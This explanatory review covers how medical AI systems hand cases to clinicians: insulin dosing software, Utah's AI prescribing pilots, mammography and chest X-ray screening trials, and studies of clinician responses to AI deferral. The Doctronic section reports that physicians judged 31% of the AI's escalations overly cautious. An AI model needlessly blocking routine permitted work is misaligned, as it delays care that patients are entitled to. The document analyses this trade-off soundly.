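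Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model conducts the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. The FDA's two published documents on the clearance describe a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service", but don't mention a language model. The patient's clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports her glucose, meals, symptoms and doses by voice, chat or keypad, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules.

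The summary published by the FDA (2025) describes four kinds of event that interrupt the routine.

| Event | What UpDoc does | Who must act next |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high glucose | Tells the patient to eat something sweet, contact her clinician or seek immediate care, depending on the plan | Patient |
| A symptom covered by the plan | Changes the dose, or locks and tells her to seek care | Patient |
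| A symptom not covered by the plan | Locks and tells her to seek care | Patient |
| Repeated dose decreases | Triggers a review by the clinician | Clinician |

In the summary, only repeated decreases bring in a clinician directly. In the other cases, the patient has to contact one herself. The lock also stops the dose from rising while a new symptom is unexplained, which is a sensible precaution, but the summary doesn't specify what dose she should take until she reaches someone.

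Reviewing repeated decreases makes sense because they compound quickly. By default, one adjustment can change a dose by up to 20%, and the software can lower it every day. A patient on 40 units could be on 32 after one day, about 26 after two and about 20 after three. Someone whose dose halves in three days may have stopped eating or have failing kidneys, and a clinician ought to find out. The FDA documents don't specify how many decreases trigger a review or how soon the clinician must respond.

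A fixed rule for symptoms avoids the problem of a language model recognising danger and still choosing the wrong action, but the software must still understand the patient. If she says she has felt "shaky and odd since lunch" and the conversation software doesn't record a symptom, the lock doesn't come on. Zheng and colleagues' phrase-matching check failed similarly when they reworded the danger signs. UpDoc's manufacturer tested the software, its security and whether people could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. Neither FDA document reports how often the conversation software recorded symptoms correctly.

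UpDoc also shows how a change plan can affect escalation. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists changes to the software's definitions of symptoms, such as "hypoglycemia symptoms", among those the company's PCCP allows. The PCCP requires the dosing logic to stay fixed. But if a new definition counts a complaint as a symptom that the clinician's plan already covers, the app might lower the dose when it would previously have locked. The company would still have to validate the change before releasing it.

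### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing AI systems that issue prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs a temporary agreement with each company, and the state's licensing division agrees not to enforce certain rules against the company. The agreements cover only state law, so they are not FDA authorisations and don't limit the FDA's powers over devices. The state doesn't endorse the products.

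The first pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug or change a dose. Its list began with 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and excludes controlled substances. The state later removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The list includes some potent drugs, such as apixaban and other blood thinners.

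The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, has a patient who wants a prescription renewed prove her identity and photograph her pill bottle or label. The system then checks a national prescription database and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. It must escalate when the case is more complex than preset thresholds allow, when information conflicts, or when the drug may be causing harm. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it to one.

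Physician review shrinks in three phases. In the first, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, which covers the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. In the third, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The first phase was originally due to end after 250 patients. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, and its own approval, before that group can move to the second phase. If the groups match the nine or more drug classes in the agreement, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals in the first phase. The change matters because reviewers would learn little about blood thinners from 250 renewals that were mostly for allergy pills. Even if they found no serious errors in 250 renewals within one group, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

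In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that physicians were still approving every renewal, and it has since set up a joint working group with the board.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician approved most of the rest, so at least one physician approved 97%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Reasons for escalation included complications and the need for new laboratory tests, according to TechTarget.

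At these percentages, the AI recommended 720 renewals and 280 escalations per 1,000 requests, and about 87 of the escalations were needless and 193 justified. If every renewal that the first physician questioned should have gone to a human, the AI missed 65 escalations, or 25% of the cases that needed one. If only the renewals that neither physician approved should have, it missed 22, or 10%. The published agreement rates of 91% and 97% look better than these miss rates because most requests were routine.

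The real miss rate could be higher. Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements, using information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the reviewer might have had no reason to object. The sample was also small, and the state has started an independent review.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overly cautious. That would help patients waiting for routine drugs, but it would also increase missed escalations unless the company can tell the 87 needless escalations from the 193 justified ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a company "gains nothing by escalating less", but escalation uses physicians' time. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that patients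 whose renewals the system refuses can get a free video consultation.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit. An outside team that attacked the system found weaknesses, which the state considered unlikely to harm ordinary users. All these results come from the phase in which a physician approved every renewal, so they can't show how safe the service would be without that check.

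Nolla Health's acne service goes further, because it diagnoses patients and starts new treatment. Utah approved it in October 2026 for 12 months from launch under the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), so the service is too new to have a track record. The AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects.

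Fixed rules called hard stops make the system refuse certain patients or escalate their cases. They cover patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne, or have organ problems or a medical history that makes the drugs unsafe. Some of these rules rely on the patient's own answers, so a woman who doesn't yet know she is pregnant won't trigger the pregnancy rule.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. In the first, which covers 100 patients, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The second stage runs to the 500th patient. The state requires physicians and the AI to agree at least 95% of the time, with no missed hard stops, before physicians can switch from approving prescriptions in advance to reviewing them afterwards. In the last stage, physicians audit at least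 10% of cases each month.

"No missed hard stops" is a strict standard, but meeting it is weak evidence of safety if few patients in the test should have triggered a stop. If 25 patients should have been stopped and the system stopped all of them, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 11%. Patients who are pregnant or have severe acne may rarely apply to a service that advertises treatment for mild acne, so the company might also have to test the rules with invented patients.

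### When nobody can take over

A handover needs someone to receive it. The insulin pump handles this better than the newer services in one respect, because it can return to a preset background rate even if the user sleeps through the alarm. This provides roughly the same treatment as an ordinary pump. It can't respond if the user's glucose falls overnight, but the user still gets insulin.

If UpDoc locks on a Saturday evening, the patient has to find care herself. She may reach her clinic's emergency line, go to hospital or wait until Monday. The FDA documents don't require the clinic to have someone on duty, and an instruction to seek medical attention helps only if she can get care. A clinician could reduce the risk by including a temporary dose in the patient's instructions for when the device locks, but that dose might be wrong if the new symptom is the first sign of a serious illness.

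Utah requires that patients in any of its pilots be able to request a free consultation with a physician at any hour. But if Doctronic's system refuses a request because it can't confirm a patient's identity or read her prescription, the agreement has it apologise and give her an email address for technical support instead. A patient with a torn label and two apixaban tablets left needs a prescriber or a pharmacist, since stopping the drug early raises her risk of a stroke.

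The agreement promises immediate physician attention for urgent cases, such as dangerous drug interactions and signs of deterioration. It doesn't mention patients who are about to run out of medication. A few days' supply could serve as a fallback dose while they wait for a physician, but the system may renew only for 30 days or more. Asking how many tablets are left would at least let the company put the most pressing cases first.

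Staffing can also fall short when many cases return to physicians at once. After a severe adverse event, Utah requires a pilot to pause automatic prescribing and have physicians review every case again. Suppose a company issues 200 prescriptions a day and its physicians normally check 10%. They would have 200 to review each day instead of 20, or 400 reviews to complete if two physicians had to approve each prescription. A few days' delay would do little harm to someone waiting for acne cream, but it could leave some patients of a renewal service without a drug they can't safely stop. A renewal service would therefore need reserve physicians before it reduced its routine checks.

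## What happened when screening programmes let AI decide how cases are read?

Screening programmes have produced the largest studies of dividing cases between AI and clinicians. They examine many people, most of them healthy, so there is a lot of routine reading to save. They have used AI to decide how many radiologists read a scan, to mark a scan as normal before a radiologist reads it, or to issue the result with no human reader. Only the last use allows escalation in the full sense, because in the other two a human decides every case. The two big breast-screening studies, MASAI in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany, kept a human reader for every woman.

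In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). They can take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, and they recall women with suspicious findings for more tests. Most of the women they recall don't have cancer.

### One radiologist or two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues checked the trial's safety after about 80,000 women had joined and counted the cancers that radiologists found at each score.

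| Score | Radiologists | Mammograms | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Over the whole trial, the software failed to score 342 of about 53,000 mammograms, and these went to ordinary double reading. That fallback worked easily because the same radiologists were already double reading for the control group. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload would have more trouble if the software failed for a whole day.

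The radiologists could see every score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after reading the images without the marks. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported what radiologists found at screening in the full trial. Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the interval cancers, which screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screen or within two years of the last one.

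| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than with standard reading, with almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers are the better test of whether the reduced reading was safe, because they occur in women whose screening had found no cancer. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers than with standard reading. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result was within the limit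 but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. The two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably have turned up at a later screen or never caused any harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some cancers of this kind never do. All 76 count as detected cancers when sensitivity is calculated, including any that would never have caused harm.

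For escalation, the trial supports only the conclusion that one radiologist with this software can replace two for about 92% of mammograms, at least in a Swedish programme with experienced readers. The trial removed a reader from most scans and also gave the remaining reader scores and marks. Removing the second reader may have caused some cancers to be missed, while the marks may have helped the remaining reader find more cancers than were missed.

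Leaving the mammograms that score 1 to 7 unread would have spared radiologists 76% of the scans in the safety analysis and missed six of the 244 cancers found, or 2.5%. Six may be an undercount, because a single radiologist read each of those low-scoring scans knowing that the software rated it as low risk. Lång and colleagues showed the scores on purpose, expecting that readers would then raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans, but seeing a low score could also have made readers miss faint cancers.

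The score is also better at detecting some kinds of cancer than others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but among interval cancers it stayed at about 45%. The update would therefore send more of the cancers that radiologists were already finding to a second reader, but not more of those they had missed. Some interval cancers are invisible at screening, so no score could have flagged them all.

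A programme can avoid this risk by letting the AI add readers but never remove them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided against recall and the AI disagreed, a panel of senior readers looked again. If the AI fails to escalate a case, the woman still gets ordinary double reading, but the live workflow adds to the readers' workload.

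### A normal tag on a scan that radiologists still read

In 2022, before MASAI reported any results, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues proposed in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* that software should read a mammogram alone when it was highly certain and refer the other cases to a radiologist. They tested this on past mammograms from German screening. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the software alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, both lower than the average radiologist's 87.2% and 93.4%. Together, the software and radiologist reached 89.8% and 94.4%.

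A weaker reader can improve the team in this way if it decides only the easy cases. The software also warned radiologists about suspicious scans as they read them, so not all of the gain came from the referral rule. The comparison also set a fairly low standard. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* points out that the model of this workflow used only the first reader's decisions, while the German programme normally has two readers.

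PRAIM studied a later version of the software, made by the company Vara, in routine screening, and this time radiologists still read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, covers 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged 56.7% of the mammograms as normal and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision. The software gave no result for the other 42% or so, which makes this a form of selective prediction.

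Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and a woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her two readers had used it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ.

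PRAIM's results depend heavily on the statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for scans tagged normal and switched to other software for harder ones, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. The researchers hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis plan. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4), so even the direction of the difference depends on the statistical model. PRAIM's 2025 results also don't include interval cancers. MASAI's random assignment makes it the stronger evidence on detection and recalls.

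PRAIM is more informative about what the software would have missed. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms with a normal tag, or about one in 5,800. Among mammograms without the tag, about one in 70 led to a cancer diagnosis, so the software separated the two groups well.

Of the 45 cancers, 20 were among 154,891 tagged scans in the AI group (13 per 100,000) and 25 were among 107,164 in the control group (23 per 100,000). Chance could only just explain a difference this large, and different radiologists read the two sets of scans. But the difference is also consistent with radiologists looking less carefully once they had seen the tag. In the AI group, their median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged scans and 30 seconds for scans on which the software gave no opinion. A person who reads a scan already labelled "normal" isn't a fully independent check on the label.

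Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The study's raw figures suggest that, for every million women screened, 567,000 mammograms would go unread. The programme would miss about 100 of the 6,200 cancers it would otherwise find, and about 6,500 fewer women without cancer would be recalled. That is about one missed cancer for every 67 false alarms avoided, and simulation can't determine whether that ratio is acceptable.

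There may be more than 100, because the estimate counts only cancers found by radiologists who may have hurried. Interval cancers among the tagged scans would help show how reliable the tag is, but not all of them would count against leaving those scans unread, since radiologists missed them too. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would make the same decisions on the scans they still read. But they would see about 14 cancers per 1,000 mammograms instead of six, and a change in the mix of cases can affect how accurately people judge them.

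### Results with no human reader

The evidence on mammograms that no radiologist reads comes from simulations. Early simulations chose which cases to clear by how suspicious they looked. Raya-Povedano and colleagues, whose work AuntMinnie describes, used 15,987 past examinations from Córdoba to simulate a system that cleared the least suspicious cases by itself. The system also recalled women with highly suspicious scans whom radiologists had not recalled.

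Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands instead used the AI's uncertainty to decide which cases radiologists should read. Their software estimates the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate is. Two radiologists read the uncertain cases, and in the others the probability alone determines whether the woman is recalled for more tests, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that, on 41,469 past examinations, this would have reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the recall or detection rate.

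Healthcare in Europe shows the one cancer found at screening that the software would have cleared. The patient was a 52-year-old woman whom radiologists had recalled after arbitration. This version of the software measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious area in the images. With two possible answers, entropy is highest when the probability is 50% and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. The rule resembles the pair of thresholds that follows from Chow's cost rule and, like them, can miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

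Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about, which reduces the benefit of handing those examinations to them. CoDoC tries to account for this.

A simulation on old images also can't show whether the thresholds will hold on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers connected Google's mammography AI to live screening in the British National Health Service, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the threshold. If the system had been issuing results without a reader, some women would have received wrong results until somebody noticed.

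Retinopathy screening already works without a human reader. The IDx-DR software escalates a case when it returns "insufficient quality", as it did for about 4% of its trial patients. This check covers only the quality of the photographs, so a sharp picture of a lesion that the software doesn't recognise passes.

The output protects patients only if they then have their eyes examined. Ten of the 38 patients without a result in the trial had the disease, and the device wrongly cleared another 25 of the 198 patients with the disease who did get a result. If all ten went to a specialist who recognised the disease, 12% of the patients with the disease would remain undetected, compared with 17% if none went. The trial measured the accuracy of the software, so a clinic can't use it to predict which figure to expect. A clinic that can widen the patient's pupils and repeat the photographs during the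 same visit depends less on a second appointment.

### Confidently normal chest X-rays and prostate scans

ChestLink reports only the chest X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, so it never has to diagnose a disease by itself. If its confidence is low or it detects an abnormality, the patient gets the same reading as they would without ChestLink. Needless escalations therefore do little harm, and the developer can set a strict threshold.

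Even with a strict threshold, the risk to a patient whose film the device clears depends on how common disease is. In the Copenhagen test, ChestLink cleared about 28% of the normal films and 0.9% of the abnormal ones. Because 72% of the films were abnormal, roughly one in 13 of those it cleared was abnormal, though the researchers judged none of these errors to be major. If only 10% of the films had been abnormal, the same clearance rates would have produced an error in roughly one in 280 cleared films. A hospital can't assume that another hospital's error rate for cleared films will apply to its own without comparing the two groups of patients.

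The British study by Storey and colleagues provides more direct evidence about unread films than MASAI does, because experts checked the films that the software would have cleared. About one in 400 of these was a clinically significant miss. This rate is not directly comparable with PRAIM's much lower one in 5,800, because a chest X-ray can show many diseases and PRAIM counted only breast cancers that the programme's own radiologists had found.

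A similar pathway for prostate MRI exists as a worked-out design. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, use it as a case study to examine the duties that EU law places on manufacturers and hospitals. The model receives MRI scans and clinical information about the patient, and looks for prostate cancer that is serious enough to matter clinically. It sorts patients into three groups:

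- If it is highly confident that there is no such cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis.
- If it thinks there is none but has low confidence, the case goes to a radiologist.
- If it thinks cancer is likely, the case also goes to a radiologist.

The model can therefore act alone to clear a patient but not to diagnose cancer. Shojaei and colleagues collected no clinical or performance data, so their case study can't show how many patients with cancer the model would clear by mistake. They cite earlier work in which AI triage of prostate scans reduced radiologists' workload by 12.5%, much less than the 57% in PRAIM's simulation. The workflow as drawn has no separate check for poor images, so a scan blurred by the patient's movement would reach a radiologist only if the blur lowered the model's confidence or made cancer seem likely.

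## What do clinicians do with the cases handed back to them?

Estimates of the benefit of a handover, including CoDoC's, usually come from decisions that clinicians made without AI. They rest on the assumption that clinicians would decide the same way after learning that an AI had abstained. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients in nine US states.

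### Treatment decisions after the AI abstains

The researchers wrote up the cases of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, and a patient may have any combination of them or none. For each patient, the clinicians decided separately whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, drugs that remove excess fluid for heart failure, and steroids for COPD.

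Each clinician treated nine of these patients in an online survey. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, an AI model scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see only some. The second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score that was likely to mislead. To continue, they had to tick a statement that the model might or might not consider the condition present, and that they should make their own assessment.

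The researchers withheld 28 of the model's 135 scores, and about nine in ten of the withheld scores were wrong. The table shows how clinicians did on those 28 decisions.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the misleading scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra omissions. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians left out 42 when the model deferred and 31 without AI. This increase was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

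The omissions rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test the difference between the groups for significance. The clinicians who had used a tool were also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

Withholding scores still seems to have worked best overall. On the other 107 decisions, for which both groups saw the scores, clinicians in the second group were right 83% of the time, compared with 76% without AI. Weighting the two sets by size gives an overall accuracy of about 77% with some scores withheld, 75% with every score shown, and 73% without AI.

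There are several reasons for caution about the omissions. The preregistered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which recovered almost completely, from 53% with the misleading scores to 62% without them (it was 63% with no AI). The cases with no AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The clinicians were also working from written cases. On a ward, they could have examined the patient again, ordered another test or asked a colleague, which might have prevented some omissions.

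The study also differs from runtime escalation because clinicians decided every treatment, and when the model abstained on one condition, they usually still saw its scores for the others. IDx-DR gives no result when it hands over a patient. Partial abstention may be more misleading than complete abstention, because two visible scores can make the third condition seem less important.

The researchers chose which scores to withhold by checking them against the patients' known diagnoses. They withheld every score they had classed as misleading, plus a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. A trigger used in a hospital has to work without the diagnoses, so it would let some misleading scores through and withhold more of the useful ones. Its benefit would probably be smaller than in the study.

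### Telling people that the AI has deferred

An earlier experiment found that telling people about a deferral helped them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people online to decide whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, but the participants didn't know that. Twenty photographs came with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both.

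Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note about the deferral, compared with 50% for guessing. The published averages imply about 56% with only the prediction and 59% with both.

Compared with no message, showing people the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on photographs the AI had misclassified and raised it by only 5.1 points on those it had classified correctly. People and the AI tended to get the same photographs right, so a correct prediction often only confirmed what people already thought.

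Whether to hide the prediction therefore depends on how often it is wrong. If those two effects stayed the same, showing it would lower accuracy only when the AI was wrong on more than about 37% of the deferred cases. Bondi and colleagues chose photographs so that the AI was wrong on half of them. It was wrong on 42% of all the photographs it had deferred on, and at that rate showing the prediction would have lowered accuracy by less than one point on average.

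Bondi's participants had one yes-or-no question to answer, with no partial advice to distract them. They also saw their "no message" photographs in the middle of a session with AI, whereas Jabbour and colleagues compared deferral with cases that participants saw before any AI appeared, so both results can be right. Two wildlife experts who took Bondi's survey also did better with the note about the deferral, although they responded differently to the other messages. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their specific findings to hold for every task or level of expertise.

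### Why people respond differently

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient doesn't have the condition. The compulsory statement should have prevented this, but someone can tick the right box and forget it a few cases later. The diagnoses partly fit this explanation. When the model deferred, clinicians missed the condition 46% of the time in patients who had it, compared with 39% without AI, and wrongly diagnosed it 21% of the time in patients who didn't, compared with 28%. Both changes mean fewer positive diagnoses, though neither was statistically significant.

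Another possibility is that clinicians think of the other conditions more easily because they can see those scores. Jabbour and colleagues tested neither explanation. They could test them by withholding all three scores for some patients, or by replacing "defers to you" with "not assessed".

Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrate harder on a photograph when they know the AI has deferred on it, but they didn't test this. They did find that people relied more on the AI's prediction when they were unsure. Showing the prediction increased agreement with the AI by 11.6 percentage points when participants had low confidence in their own answers and by 4.5 points when they had high confidence. This matters for handovers because cases that are difficult for a device are often difficult for people too.

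### Repeated handovers

The direct evidence on what happens over a series of handovers comes from people who aren't clinicians. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The AI advised one group on all eight decisions. It gave the other group no advice on two of the first six, but advised them on both of the last two.

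Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill most highly, 53% of the final recommendations led to a change of answer in the group that had experienced abstention, compared with 38% in the group that always received advice. Among everyone else the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Acceptance fell over the session among the self-rated experts who always received advice, but not among those who sometimes received none.

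Wolczynski and colleagues think that abstention spares confident users the effort of weighing another recommendation. These users reported less mental effort, but the researchers estimated that this accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of the difference in acceptance. The AI's advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could only help. A doctor who responded the same way to a medical device might also accept more of its mistakes.

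A different problem arises when most of the cases handed over have the same answer. In Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy experiment, 226 people each classified the galaxies in 150 photographs as smooth or not smooth. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, participants recognised 62% of the smooth ones, compared with 72% when the two types were equally common. After a long run of identical answers, they seem to have doubted themselves and switched to the wrong one. Their accuracy did not fall over the session, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

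People who search for rare objects usually make the opposite mistake and miss them. A radiologist who receives mostly abnormal films from a device might therefore start to doubt correct findings or fail to recognize the occasional normal film. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning users that the mix is uneven, but haven't tested a warning.

### Evidence from ordinary AI assistance

Most of what is known about the long-term risks comes from clinicians who use AI as an assistant, without cases being handed back to them. One risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. With escalation, the concern is that a clinician who still reviews unflagged cases will too readily accept the device's output on one it should have flagged. The short reading times for mammograms tagged as normal in PRAIM may be a sign of this bias.

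*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median sensitivity for cancers that an AI had failed to mark was 71% when they read without the AI and 39% with it. This suggests that clinicians can treat the absence of a flag as reassurance, but the test set deliberately contained many AI errors, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic.

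Wrong suggestions can have an even larger effect. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was advice from an AI. When the advice was wrong, the least experienced chose the right category for 20% of the mammograms, down from 80%, and the most experienced for 46%, down from 82%. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

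Clinicians can also read a case correctly and still make the wrong decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors read breast images alongside wrong AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where the trainees had categorised the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

Needless escalations carry the opposite risk, alert fatigue, which *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* describes as a loss of responsiveness after frequent alerts of little value. A sepsis model used in hundreds of US hospitals produced many such alerts. According to Sánchez, about 88% of its alerts were false, and it still missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes.

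Escalated cases may cause a different kind of fatigue than alerts do, because a doctor can dismiss an alert but has to decide a case that a device hands to her. She might decide too quickly, for example by approving a prescription renewal after a glance. The published results of Doctronic's pilot don't show whether its overly cautious escalations affected physicians' attention to the other escalated cases.

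Clinicians may also lose skills they no longer practise. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection system, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could explain part of the drop, and three months is too short to tell whether a loss of skill would last.

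The endoscopists continued to perform every examination themselves. A device that clears normal X-rays would go further by removing those films from the radiologist's workload. Trainees would then see fewer examples of normal variation, which they need in order to recognise disease. A hospital could return some routine films to the radiologists' queue, which would also make the mix of cases more balanced. This would reduce the amount of work saved, and the idea needs testing.

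### What a handover message should contain

Bondi's results support telling clinicians clearly that the device has handed over the decision, and leaving out its prediction if such predictions are often wrong. Jabbour's results suggest adding that the device has not ruled the condition out. The message "Pneumonia not assessed: please decide whether to treat" would be harder to mistake for reassurance than "the model defers to you", though researchers have not yet compared the two.

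The message should probably also give the reason for the handover, because the clinician's next step depends on it. If the photograph is blurred, she can take another. If the patient has reported a danger sign, she needs to know exactly what the patient reported and when. This is information about the patient, so the argument for hiding a doubtful prediction doesn't apply. The FDA's advice on what a treatment device should display in fallback mode follows the same principle. For an urgent case, the message should also state how long the patient can wait and what the device is doing in the meantime.

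None of these experiments tested a message that gave a reason. In Wolczynski's study, the message was "No advice available". Participants had read beforehand that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, but it actually withheld advice at random. A truthful, specific reason might work better, or it might make clinicians focus too narrowly on the problem it names.

Another design shows the prediction only after the clinician has recorded her own decision. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI whose accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half decided before seeing the AI's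 answer and could then revise their decision, while the others saw the AI's answer first.

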